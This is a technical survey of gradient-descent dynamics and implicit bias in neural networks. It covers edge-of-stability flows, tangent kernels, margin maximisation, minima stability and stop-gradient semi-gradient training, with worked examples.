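Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and its central flow from the same starting points on six architectures, each trained with squared loss and with cross-entropy. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer classified a subset of CIFAR-10, and an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model sorted short sequences. In one run of the vision transformer with η = 0.01, the first Hessian eigenvalue reached 2/η = 200 at about step 2,900 and the second at about step 3,600. Gradient flow moved steadily away from the actual parameters, while the central flow stayed close to them throughout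 and also predicted the average loss and the variance of the oscillation along each unstable direction.

The approximation worsens as the step size grows. At very large step sizes, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does. Large spikes and higher derivatives that the cubic expansion ignores can also make gradient descent depart from the central flow. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss. Replacing the smooth activation GELU with ReLU gradually degraded the match. The approximation is also poor for the product model, because its swings are nearly as large as its parameters. Starting from (2.2, 0.6), the central flow ends at (2, 1), where the sharpness is exactly 5, while gradient descent ends at a sharpness of 4.41.

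The derivation is heuristic. In a 2026 talk, Cohen marked the averaging steps as not rigorous, and the main support for the central flow is its numerical accuracy. The experiments used small networks because computing the flow takes a lot of computation. They also used full batches. Minibatch noise produces its own fluctuations, which push the sharpness down before it reaches 2/η, and nobody knows whether stochastic gradient descent follows such a central flow.

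Cohen and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. The flow tracks these estimates along with the parameters. At the edge of stability, however, the estimates usually settled at values determined by the current parameters, so an equation in the parameters alone approximately describes their path. The oscillation, which the flow represents as a curvature penalty, speeds up training with RMSProp. When the researchers switched off this penalty, the flow entered sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly.

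### Rod flow and edge flow

The central flow sets the size of the oscillation instantly, so it leaves out the cycles of self-stabilization. Two models from 2026 give the oscillation its own equation instead.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive parameter settings as the ends of a rod. The rod has a midpoint w̄ and a half-length vector δ, which points from the midpoint to one end. At the edge of stability δ changes sign at every step, but the matrix δδᵀ changes slowly. To leading order, the midpoint follows the average of the gradients at the two ends,

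dw̄/dt = −½[∇L(w̄ + δ) + ∇L(w̄ − δ)],

and a second equation governs δδᵀ. The exact update rules for w̄ and δδᵀ follow from gradient descent by algebra. The approximation comes in when these rules become differential equations.

Regis and Chewi prove that, on a quadratic loss, the rod shrinks to nothing if the curvature is below 2/η and grows if the curvature is above it. For the loss Sw²/2 − Qw⁴/4 with positive Q and S > 2/η, a rod centred at zero has a stable squared half-length of (S − 2/η)/Q. Gradient descent oscillates between w and −w at the same value of w², because it takes w to −w when 2w = η(Sw − Qw³).

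They also compared the two flows on three small networks, starting after the turbulent first phase of the edge of stability. Rod flow was more accurate than the central flow on a convolutional network but less accurate on a fully connected network and a transformer. Both were far closer to gradient descent than gradient flow was.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, criticises rod flow for missing self-stabilization when the sharpness first reaches the threshold. Edge flow keeps the same equation for the midpoint, with δ = xq, but separates the direction q from the size x. The direction turns towards the top eigenvector of H, and the size follows

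dx/dt = (S(w̄) − 2/η)x.

Because x takes time to grow, the sharpness first overshoots 2/η and then oscillates around it with decreasing amplitude, as it does in real training. On a small convolutional network, edge flow reproduced these oscillations, while the central flow kept the sharpness at the threshold. The two flows followed the overall path about equally well.

Edge flow also suggests a cause for the loss spikes at this stage. When x becomes large, the midpoint's path turns sharply, and a coarse step overshoots the turn. Computing the path with finer steps, while leaving the threshold at 2/η, removed the spikes in a small fully connected network. The equations have a unique solution, at least for a short time, but Marion's derivation is heuristic, and no one has yet bounded the distance between the solution and gradient descent.

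### Three time scales

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looks for a limit in which the central flow would be exact. Letting η go to zero doesn't work, because the threshold then goes to infinity and the oscillation never starts. Berthier keeps η fixed and writes the loss as g + εh, where g forms a valley with a flat floor and the small term εh slopes along it. Training then has three time scales:

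| Motion | Typical number of steps | With ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping across the valley | 1 | 1 |
| Self-stabilization cycle | 1/√ε | 100 |
| Movement along the valley | 1/ε | 10,000 |

As ε goes to zero, the time scales separate and the slowest motion becomes the central flow. This limit also defines σ² precisely as the average of the squared oscillation over one self-stabilization cycle. The derivation is formal. It expands the motion in powers of √ε and matches terms, without proving that the expansion converges. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

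The analysis also explains why the oscillation keeps fluctuating when several eigenvalues are at the threshold. A steady oscillation along a single direction a gives the matrix aaᵀ, which has rank one. Holding several eigenvalues at the threshold generally requires a Σ of higher rank, so the direction must keep changing for aaᵀ to average to Σ. In neural networks, the fluctuations die down when only one eigenvalue is at the threshold, but Berthier leaves open which property of the networks' losses causes this.

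Berthier also constructs a two-parameter example where the central flow fails. The valley's curvature rises as training moves along it. If εh has no slope across the valley, the displacement x shrinks almost to zero before the curvature reaches 2/η. Gradient descent then travels far past the threshold before x is large enough to have any effect. By that time the correction is so strong that training diverges. A slight sideways slope keeps x from becoming too small and restores the agreement between gradient descent and the central flow. Berthier conjectures that some such disturbance, possibly noise or rounding error, is necessary in general.

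In a later paper, Regis and Chewi connected the central flow and rod flow through the edge coupling, a function of two parameter settings that Litman introduced in 2026:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

Its gradient is zero exactly when a gradient descent step takes w to w′ and another takes w′ back to w. In terms of the midpoint and half-length, half of A is approximately

L(w̄) + ½δᵀ(H − (2/η)I)δ.

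A corrected version of rod flow moves w̄ downhill on the exact function and δ uphill. Moving uphill lengthens δ in directions with curvature above 2/η and shortens it in the others. To obtain the central flow, Regis and Chewi replace δδᵀ with the matrix Σ that maximises the approximate expression. A maximum exists only if no eigenvalue of H exceeds 2/η, and Σ must then be zero outside the directions with curvature equal to 2/η. They also require these conditions to continue to hold as w̄ moves, which determines Σ.

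The two flows therefore average over different time scales. Rod flow averages out only the jumps, while the central flow also averages out the self-stabilization cycles. Unlike the original, the corrected rod flow can follow training through the first arrival at the threshold.

The same construction gives both kinds of flow for heavy ball momentum, Adam, and AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay). In a test with AdamW on a fully connected network, both flows followed the parameters more accurately than the corresponding flow without oscillations. These results don't bound the error on a general network.

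### Sharpness as a kernel eigenvalue

For squared loss, the threshold also limits the tangent kernel. With n training examples and errors e_i, the loss is Σ e_i²/(2n), and its matrix of second derivatives is

H = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ + (1/n) Σ e_i ∇²f(x_i).

The first term has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G/n, where G is the tangent-kernel matrix on the training inputs. The second term goes to zero as the errors do, so when the errors are small, the sharpness is approximately the largest eigenvalue of G/n. In the product model, K(1, 1) = u² + v² is exactly equal to the sharpness when uv = 2. At the start of the run in the table, where the error is −0.68, K(1, 1) is 5.2 and the sharpness is 4.93.

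As in the fixed-kernel regime, a step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − ηλ/n, so the outputs overshoot by more than the original error if λ exceeds 2n/η. The step size therefore limits how strongly the outputs can respond to errors. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2021 that Kopitkov and Indelman had already seen the kernel's largest eigenvalue level off at this threshold under squared loss. Little progressive sharpening can occur when the kernel is fixed, and Cohen and colleagues found less of it as width increased.

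Cross-entropy weakens the cap on the kernel because the sharpness also depends on the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. With two classes, this derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. For a single example, the kernel can therefore be about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5 before the sharpness reaches 2/η. Late in training with cross-entropy, Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness fall while the largest eigenvalue of the kernel was still rising.

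The central flow has a simple form in function space too. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, removing the component of the parameter velocity along ∇S replaces the tangent kernel with

K(x, x′) − (∇f(x) · ∇S)(∇f(x′) · ∇S)/‖∇S‖².

This is still a kernel, because it is the dot product of the output gradients after removing their components along ∇S. The function therefore moves by steepest descent under the reduced kernel, which corrects errors more slowly when correcting them would change the sharpness. At (2, 1) in the product model, ∇f(1) is (1, 2) and ∇S is (4.8, 3.6), so K(1, 1) falls from 5 to 1. On the central flow, the slope approaches 2 at about a fifth of the speed it would have under the full kernel.

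In the 2024 experiments, the outputs of real networks generally agreed with the central flow's predictions, while gradient flow took a different path through function space. At larger step sizes, the networks' outputs on test examples began to differ visibly from the central flow's, even where the training losses still matched.

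## Which function is learned when many fit the data

A model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit its data in infinitely many ways, and the training loss does not distinguish between them. Training still ends at a particular function. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some functions that fit the data rather than others. It can depend on the parametrisation, the starting point and the step size.

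### Two slopes and one data point

Suppose a model has the form f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and its only training example has input (1, 2) and answer 5. Every pair of slopes with a₁ + 2a₂ = 5 fits this example.

Suppose the slopes themselves are the parameters and start at zero. With r = a₁ + 2a₂ − 5, the gradient of the loss r²/2 is r(1, 2), so the slopes can only move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). They stop at (1, 2), where this line meets a₁ + 2a₂ = 5. This fit has the smallest a₁² + a₂² of all the fits, as in least-norm interpolation with a fixed kernel.

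Now write each slope as a difference of squares, a_i = p_i² − q_i², and start all four parameters at α > 0. The slopes again start at zero, and the model can compute the same functions as before. Gradient flow gives dp_i/dt = −2r x_i p_i and dq_i/dt = 2r x_i q_i. If s is the integral of −r over training, then p_i = αe^(2s x_i) and q_i = αe^(−2s x_i), and so

a_i = 2α² sinh(4s x_i), or equivalently arcsinh(a_i/(2α²)) = 4s x_i.

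The left side of the second equation is the derivative with respect to a_i of the convex function

Q(a) = Σ [a_i arcsinh(a_i/(2α²)) − √(a_i² + 4α⁴) + 2α²].

So the gradient of Q at the end of training is a multiple of the input (1, 2). By Lagrange multipliers, this is the condition for minimising Q among the slopes that fit the data point. The flow therefore ends at the fit with the smallest Q, although the loss does not include Q.

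For large α, Q is approximately Σ a_i²/(4α²), and minimising it gives (1, 2) again. For small α, it is approximately ln(1/α²) Σ |a_i|. A unit of a₂ raises the output by 2 and a unit of a₁ raises it by only 1, so the cheapest way to reach 5 is to use a₂ alone, which gives (0, 2.5). For any α, we can find the end point from a₂ = a₁√(4 + a₁²/α⁴), which follows from the formula for sinh of a doubled argument:

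| Initial size α | Final a₁ | Final a₂ | Sum of absolute slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.42 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| limit α → 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On the input (1, 0), the two extreme fits predict 1 and 0. The data, the loss and the set of available functions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the parametrisation and the initial size of the parameters.

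*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) proves that Q has this role for any number of inputs and examples, provided the flow reaches zero loss. The model follows a mirror flow, and large α puts it in the fixed-kernel regime. The choice of α matters most when few of the true slopes are nonzero. If k of the d slopes are nonzero, minimising Σ |a_i| recovers them well from a number of examples proportional to k log d, while minimising Σ a_i² needs a number proportional to d.

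Getting close to the small-α limit can require extremely small initial parameters. Woodworth and colleagues need only a moderately large α to guarantee a nearly minimal Σ a_i², but they need an exponentially small α to guarantee a nearly minimal Σ |a_i|. If the input in the example were (1, 1.1), the unwanted slope a₁ would shrink only roughly in proportion to α^0.18, so reducing it by a factor of 10 would mean dividing α by about 300,000.

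A function like Q doesn't always exist. Shamir and Vardi proved that for a single ReLU neuron with squared loss, no nonconstant function of the weights expresses the implicit bias exactly.

### When only the direction settles

In classification, the loss often has no minimiser, so we ask where the parameters head during training. For labels y = ±1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−yf(x))). Suppose the network is homogeneous of degree k, meaning that multiplying all its parameters by λ > 0 multiplies its output by λ^k, as in a ReLU network with k layers and no biases. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the parameters always lowers the loss, and under gradient flow they grow without bound. The predicted class depends only on their direction, θ/‖θ‖.

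The margin of a parameter direction is the smallest value of y_i f(x_i; θ)/‖θ‖^k over the training examples, and a larger margin is better. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent for linear classifiers on separable data converges to the direction with the largest margin.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of this result to deep networks. They assume that the summed loss is below log 2 at some time. The network must then classify every example correctly, because a single misclassified example contributes at least log 2. From that time on, gradient flow never lowers a smoothed version of the margin, which for the exponential loss e^(−yf(x)) is −log(total loss)/‖θ‖^k. The smoothed margin differs from the true margin by at most (log n)/‖θ‖^k, which vanishes as the parameters grow. They also showed that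 if the parameter directions at a sequence of times converge, their limit is a stationary point of the margin-maximisation problem.

Their proof left open the possibility that the direction keeps turning forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out by proving that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. Besides homogeneity and a low enough loss, they require the network to be locally Lipschitz and "definable", a technical condition that excludes endless oscillation. Linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers qualify. Without definability, the flow can spiral without settling on a direction, even for smooth homogeneous functions. The theorem makes no assumption about the width or the initial parameters, but homogeneity excludes biases and skip connections.

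A stationary point does not always have the largest margin. Suppose the two-slope model must classify the single input (1, 2) as +1. The squared length of its parameters is at least |a₁| + |a₂|, so the margin is at most 2, which it reaches when only p₂ is nonzero. But if p₂ and q₂ start at exactly zero, they stay there, and the flow converges to the direction of p₁, with margin 1.

Wide two-layer networks can avoid such traps. Chizat and Bach (2020) show in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* that, in the infinite-width limit, the learned classifier solves a convex margin problem, whose stationary points are all global solutions. For ReLU neurons, the norm in this problem is the smallest total of |outgoing weight| × ‖incoming weights‖ that can produce the function. As in their 2018 theorem on global minima, the neurons must be homogeneous and start in sufficiently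 varied directions. They also assume that the distribution of neurons converges in direction after rescaling, and make a similar assumption about the gradients. Ji and Telgarsky point out that neither assumption had been proved in this setting.

These limits don't depend on the initial scale, whereas the fixed-kernel regime does. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) examines how both can be true. In the two-slope classifier, both are true because the limit can take a very long time to appear. The relation a₂ = a₁√(4 + a₁²/α⁴) still holds, so a₂/a₁ starts near 2, the kernel solution, and grows to infinity for every α. With α = 0.1, the ratio reaches 10 when the loss is about 0.12. With α = 1, the ratio is only 2.18 when the loss is 0.01, and it doesn't reach 10 until the loss is about 10⁻⁸⁹. For large initial parameters, the kernel solution therefore better describes any practical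 training run.

### Features learned one at a time

Small initial parameters also make the loss stay almost constant for long stretches of training, separated by sudden drops. Suppose the difference-of-squares model is trained instead on two examples, input (1, 0) with answer 2 and input (0, 1) with answer 1, with their losses added. Starting from α = 0.001, the loss stays near 2.5 until t ≈ 1.8, when a₁ rises to 2. It then stays near 0.5 until t ≈ 3.5, when a₂ rises to 1. With α = 10⁻⁶, the drops come roughly twice as late, at about 3.5 and 6.9, but each takes no longer than before.

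Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this pattern into an algorithm for two-layer networks with squared loss. They divide the neurons into active ones, which shape the output, and dormant ones, whose parameters are close to zero. Let R(x) be the answer minus the output of the active neurons. The utility U of a dormant neuron is the average over the data of its own output times R(x), calculated with the neuron's parameters scaled to length 1. The algorithm alternates between two phases:

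- **Plateau.** Each dormant neuron turns towards directions of higher utility. If its output is quadratic in its parameters, their length ρ grows according to dρ/dt = 2Uρ. The plateau ends when the first dormant neuron reaches length 1.
- **Drop.** That neuron joins the active ones, which then lower the loss together until they reach a stationary point. This changes R, and with it the utilities of the remaining dormant neurons.

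This also explains the fit (0, 2.5) in the first example. Each slope acts as one neuron. At the start R = 5, so the largest possible utility is 5 for a₁ and 10 for a₂. Starting from α = 0.001, p₂ reaches length 1 at t ≈ 0.35, when p₁ is still about 0.03. The second slope then fits the data point by itself, so R becomes zero and the first slope stops growing.

Kunin and colleagues prove that the algorithm matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks, which have a separate product u_i v_i for each slope, in the limit as the initial parameters go to zero. They show that it coincides with an earlier algorithm by Pesme and Flammarion, who had already characterised this limit. The proof assumes that the inputs have no accidental linear dependencies. Whether the algorithm matches gradient flow in general remains open.

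Simulations support the conjecture that fully connected two-layer linear networks learn one rank at a time, at the times and loss levels the algorithm predicts. For linear transformers with only attention layers, the algorithm reproduces earlier results in which the model learns regression along one principal component of the inputs at a time. The timing formula for these transformers gives only lower bounds because it assumes that the attention heads align instantly.

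The most ambitious application is modular addition, where a network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Kunin and colleagues encode each number as a cyclic shift of a fixed vector and use neurons with a squared activation. They prove that a dormant neuron has the highest utility when its weights are cosine waves at the strongest frequency in that vector. To analyse the drop in loss, however, they assume that a whole group of neurons with this frequency becomes active at once. Under this assumption, the network learns frequencies from strongest to weakest. In an experiment with p = 20 and three frequencies of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, gradient descent learned them in that order and closely followed the algorithm run from the same starting point.

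### What a large step rules out

These results all concern gradient flow or very small steps. With a larger step size η, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) uses this limit on the parameters to derive a limit on the function. It studies two-layer ReLU networks with a single input x and the loss (1/2n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)².

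Such a network computes a piecewise linear function. A neuron c max(0, wx + b) adds a kink at τ = −b/w, where the slope changes by |cw|. The total curvature ∫ |f″(x)| dx is the sum of the absolute slope changes at all the kinks. If f fits the data exactly and no kink lies on a data point, then

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2

for every fit that is stable at step size η. Here g is a weight that depends only on the training inputs.

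Where all errors are zero, the sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ. This eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average output gradient, (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i), so a lower bound on that length gives a lower bound on the sharpness.

The output bias has derivative 1 at every input and contributes exactly 1. Now consider a neuron that is active on a fraction P of the inputs, and let m be the mean of those inputs and D their mean distance from the kink. The averages of its derivatives with respect to w, b and c are cPm, cP and P|w|D. Their squares add up to

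c²P²(1 + m²) + w²P²D² ≥ 2|cw| P²D√(1 + m²),

because the sum of two squares is at least twice the product. This step removes the dependence on how the neuron divides its slope change between c and w. A neuron can be active to the right or to the left of its kink, so g(τ) is the smaller of the two values of P²D√(1 + m²). Adding up the neurons gives

sharpness ≥ 1 + 2∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx.

Stability requires the sharpness to be at most 2/η. Subtracting 1 and halving gives the bound, including its constant.

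The limit is strictest near the middle of the data. With training inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a function with a single kink can have the following slope changes:

| Position of the kink | Weight g | Largest slope change, η = 0.1 | Largest slope change, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 33 | 5.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.045 | 212 | 34 |
| 2.5 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

Mulayoff and colleagues show that the same bound holds for stochastic gradient descent with independent batches, because its average step is a full gradient step. If some kinks lie on data points, the bound has an extra term that depends on the number of surplus neurons.

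In their main experiment, they trained a network of 80 neurons on ten points with 200 different step sizes, always from the same initial parameters. The fitted functions became smoother as the step size grew, especially near the middle of the data. One fit at a large step size was flat in the middle but bent sharply outside the range of the data, where the bound imposes no limit. In further tests with moderate initial parameters, all step sizes below a threshold led to the same minimum. The theorem allows this, because it only rules out some end points and doesn't determine which of the others training will reach.

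### Noisy labels and many inputs

A smoother fit to the training data may not be more accurate. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) connects the curvature bound to accuracy when the labels contain noise. With such labels, a stable network generally can't pass through every training point. For n evenly spaced inputs and labels of pure noise, the paper proves that exact fits are stable only if the step size is at most of order 1/n².

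They therefore drop the assumption of zero loss. The errors now contribute to the matrix of second derivatives, and the bound becomes

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + M√(2L),

where L is the training loss and all inputs lie between −M and M, with M at least 1. Away from the edges of the data, this limits the ordinary total curvature. There are then few enough possible functions that, with enough data, the training loss of every stable solution must be close to its expected loss on new examples.

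When the labels are a true function plus Gaussian noise, Qiao and colleagues bound the mean squared error by order n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. Ten times as much data thus reduces the bound by a factor of about 6.3. The n^(−4/5) rate is nearly the best possible for true functions of bounded total curvature, and no fixed-kernel method can guarantee it for all of them.

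The result covers the error only at training inputs away from the edges of their range, such as the middle two-thirds for uniformly distributed inputs. It also requires that the parameters stay bounded, that the total curvature of the true function not be too large for the step size, and that the trained network fit the labels at least as well as the true function does. Gradient descent met this last condition in the experiments over a wide range of step sizes, but Qiao and colleagues have not proved that it always will.

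*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) shows that networks with several inputs also obey a stability bound when they fit the data exactly, and that some functions are unstable at every positive step size. But Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, find that the statistical benefit of stability shrinks quickly as the number of inputs d grows.

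The analysis assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Each neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary. If this boundary is at distance t from the centre, the neuron's coefficient in the stability bound is of order (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.9, this expression is 0.001 in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten. Neurons that are active only near the edge of the ball can therefore have very large weights without making the minimum sharp. In high dimensions, most of the data is near the edge. In ten dimensions, 65% of the ball's volume lies more than 0.9 from the centre. The number of directions in which a neuron can separate a few points from the rest also grows exponentially with the dimension.

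Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training loss and expected loss still vanishes as the number of training examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving this worst-case gap takes about 45 times as much data. For networks trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights directly, an upper bound of order n^(−1/4) holds for any number of inputs, so 16 times as much data halves the bound.

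In one experiment, 2,048 neurons were trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With step size η = 0.9 and no weight decay, each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the data, and the mean squared error was 1.105, close to the variance of the noise. With η = 0.01 and weight decay, all neurons remained active and the error was 0.055. The runs differ in both step size and weight decay, so they don't isolate the effect of either, but they show that reaching a flat minimum was not enough to prevent overfitting.

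### Large steps in diagonal linear networks

For diagonal linear networks, we can say more precisely which function is learned with finite steps. Each slope is a product a_i = u_i v_i, where every u_i starts at the same small positive number and every v_i starts at zero. The substitution p = (u + v)/2, q = (u − v)/2 turns uv into p² − q², so this is the difference-of-squares model in other coordinates, with initial size α_i = ½√|c_i|, where c_i = u_i² − v_i².

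As in the product model, gradient flow conserves c_i, while a finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²g_i², where g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to a_i. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) proves that if descent converges to an exact fit, that fit minimises the same quantity as the fit gradient flow reaches, but with the final c_i in place of the initial ones and up to a small correction. The paper shows that this correction is negligible for reasonable step sizes. It also proves that descent converges for constant step sizes below a certain limit.

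When the initial parameters are small, the quantity is approximately Σ ln(1/α_i)|a_i|. Reducing all the α_i by the same factor brings training closer to minimising Σ |a_i|, which favours sparse fits. Reducing them unequally penalises some slopes more than others, and the slopes with the largest gradients during training are penalised most.

This explains why large steps have opposite effects on full-batch and minibatch descent. Suppose only a few of the true slopes b_i are nonzero and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. At the start of full-batch training, g_i is approximately −b_i, so large steps mostly penalise the slopes that should be nonzero. If each batch contains a single example, the penalty is spread much more evenly across the slopes, because g_i² averages ‖b‖² + 2b_i², which is at most three times as large for one slope as for another.

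In an experiment with 20 examples, 30 inputs and three nonzero slopes, increasing the step size lowered the test loss for single-example descent but raised it for full-batch descent. Close to the largest step size at which full-batch descent converged, the slopes that should have been nonzero oscillated and drifted towards zero. Even and colleagues prove how the total size of the effect depends on the training losses. They explain how the effect is distributed across the slopes by observing that the first few gradients largely determine the pattern, but they checked this observation only in simulations.

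### From small models to large ones

These theorems concern models with one hidden layer, linear outputs or very special data, and they are far from explaining why large networks generalise, which remains an open question. According to Even and colleagues, the implicit bias of two-layer ReLU networks is not fully understood, even under gradient flow. Margin results for homogeneous networks don't cover the skip connections in modern architectures, and they assume that the model eventually classifies all its training data correctly. A language model can't do this when the same text has several different continuations in the training data.

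Some of the mechanisms do appear in larger networks. Ji and Telgarsky found that normalised margins settled during training on CIFAR-10 for a DenseNet, an image classifier whose skip connections and biases put it outside their theorem. This supports convergence in direction, but it doesn't show that the limit has a large margin or that the margin explains the test accuracy. Full-batch training also keeps the sharpness near 2/η in many architectures, but whether limited sharpness implies a simple function depends on the architecture. Mulayoff and colleagues point out that in deep linear networks, minima that compute different functions can be equally sharp, so stability doesn't favour any of these functions over the others.

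The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that these biases already explain generalisation in large models. It doesn't affect the narrower conclusion that the data and the set of available functions don't determine what a model learns, which the two-slope example establishes. Results from the small models are also a reason to distrust simple rules for large ones, such as "larger steps generalise better". In the sparse regression experiment, that rule holds for single-example descent but fails for full-batch descent.

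## Learning rules that are not the gradient of any loss

The training rules so far all use the gradient of a loss, though some rescale or approximate it. Some widely used methods instead train a model towards targets that the model helps to compute. They treat these targets as constants when differentiating, although the targets change with the model. The resulting update may not be the gradient of any loss, in which case the energy-decay identity does not apply and training could cycle.

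### Stop-gradients and semi-gradients

Suppose a game pays 1 per round, and after each round a fair coin flip determines whether the game continues. The expected total payment V satisfies V = 1 + V/2, so V = 2. A model can estimate V from single rounds by comparing its estimate with the target 1 + yV, where y is 1 if the game continues and 0 if it ends. The squared loss for one round is (V − 1 − yV)²/2.

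Differentiating both occurrences of V gives the wrong answer. The average loss is ((V − 1)² + 1)/4, which has its minimum at V = 1. If we hold the target constant, the derivative is V − 1 − yV. Its average is V/2 − 1, which is zero at the correct value, V = 2.

PyTorch and JAX, the standard software for training neural networks, provide an operation for this purpose, the stop-gradient. It returns its input unchanged, but its derivative is zero. Shen and colleagues carry the operation over to function space by writing the loss with two arguments, O[f₁, f₂]. The first stands for the occurrences of the model that training differentiates, and the second for those inside a stop-gradient. Only the first is nudged in the first variation:

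δL[f; h] = d/dε O[f + εh, f], evaluated at ε = 0.

The semi-gradient is the function g[f] for which this equals ⟨g[f], h⟩ in every direction h. The semi-gradient flow is df/dt = −g[f].

### Stationary points are fixed points

Many stop-gradient losses have the form

L(f) = ½ E‖f(x) − sg{T[f, y](x)}‖²,

where sg marks the stop-gradient, y is a random label and T is an operator that computes the target from the current model and the label. The target may depend on f in complicated ways, but it must be affine in y. In the coin game, the target 1 + yV meets this condition.

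The regression principle of Shen and colleagues states that f is a stationary point exactly when

f(x) = T[f, ȳ(x)](x) at every training input x,

where ȳ(x) is the mean label for the input x. In other words, the stationary points are the fixed points of the target operator.

To prove it, add εh to the f outside the stop-gradient. The loss changes by

ε E[(f − T) · h] + (ε²/2) E‖h‖².

Dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero leaves the first average. Because T is affine in y, averaging over the labels at a fixed x replaces y with ȳ(x). The semi-gradient is therefore g[f](x) = f(x) − T[f, ȳ(x)](x).

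If g is zero everywhere, f is stationary. If g is nonzero at some input, it points in roughly the same direction at nearby inputs, because it is continuous. Choosing h to be a small bump around that input, pointing in the same direction, makes the first variation positive, so f is not stationary. The second case requires the mean target to be continuous and the training inputs to have positive probability in every small region of the input space.

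The principle does not guarantee that a fixed point exists or is unique. Shen and colleagues give a simple check for losses in which the label's coefficient doesn't depend on f. The loss is then ½‖g[f]‖² plus a constant, so if exactly one function attains this constant, it is the only stationary point.

The coin game does not pass this check, because V multiplies the random y. Its average loss is

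½(V/2 − 1)² + V²/8.

The second term comes from the variance of the target. Ordinary gradient descent also reduces this term by making V smaller, so it ends at 1. The semi-gradient omits this term.

### A test for whether any loss exists

A semi-gradient could still be the ordinary gradient of some other loss. For a model with two outputs, this would require ∂g₁/∂f₂ = ∂g₂/∂f₁, because both would be the same mixed second derivative of that loss. In function space the condition is

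⟨Dg h₁, h₂⟩ = ⟨h₁, Dg h₂⟩ for all directions h₁ and h₂,

where Dg h is the rate at which g changes when f moves in the direction h. Since g = f − T[f] and the first term always satisfies the condition, it is enough to test T. A single pair of directions that violates the equality rules out every twice-differentiable loss under that inner product.

Suppose the target for the first output is f₁ − f₂ and the target for the second is f₁ + f₂. Moving each output toward its target gives the flow df₁/dt = −f₂ and df₂/dt = f₁. The only fixed point is (0, 0), and from any other start the outputs circle it forever. This flow can't be gradient descent on a loss, because the loss would have to fall all the way around the circle and still return to its starting value.

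A rule that fails the test can still converge. If the targets are f₂ for the first output and 0 for the second, the derivatives are again asymmetric, but f₂ decays to zero and f₁ therefore does too. Convergence has to be proved separately for each rule.

*Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to the parameters of networks that learn without labels. These networks encode two views of the same data, such as two crops of an image, and predict one encoding from the other. The trivial solution, called collapse, gives every input the same encoding. To avoid collapse, methods such as SimSiam apply a stop-gradient to the target encoding.

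Ponce and colleagues prove that the resulting updates are in general not the gradient of any smooth function. They also prove that, when both parts of the network are linear, minimising the original loss without a stop-gradient always leads to collapse. The stop-gradient procedure has other equilibria, which are in general stable, so training that starts near one converges to it. But in their video experiments, the procedure did not appear to converge, although classification accuracy rose for a while.

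### Flow maps

For some image generators, researchers have proved convergence of the semi-gradient flow. A diffusion or flow-matching model starts from random noise and follows a velocity field v until the noise becomes an image. This can require hundreds of evaluations of the network. A flow map F(a, b, x) instead takes a point x at sampling time a directly to its position at a later time b. The usual parametrisation is

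F(a, b, x) = x + (b − a) f(a, b, x),

where f is the average velocity over the jump.

If we start further along the same path, we still end at the same point, so the true flow map F\* satisfies

∂F\*/∂a + (∂F\*/∂x) v(a, x) = 0.

In terms of f, this becomes f = v + (b − a)(∂f/∂a + (∂f/∂x)v). The MeanFlow method trains f towards the right-hand side and applies a stop-gradient to the terms containing derivatives of f. It replaces the unknown v with a random sample velocity whose mean at x is v.

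By the regression principle, a stationary f must satisfy the equation above. The map's output F is then constant along a true path that ends at time b. At the end of the path the jump has length zero, so F equals the end point there. The true flow map is therefore the only stationary point.
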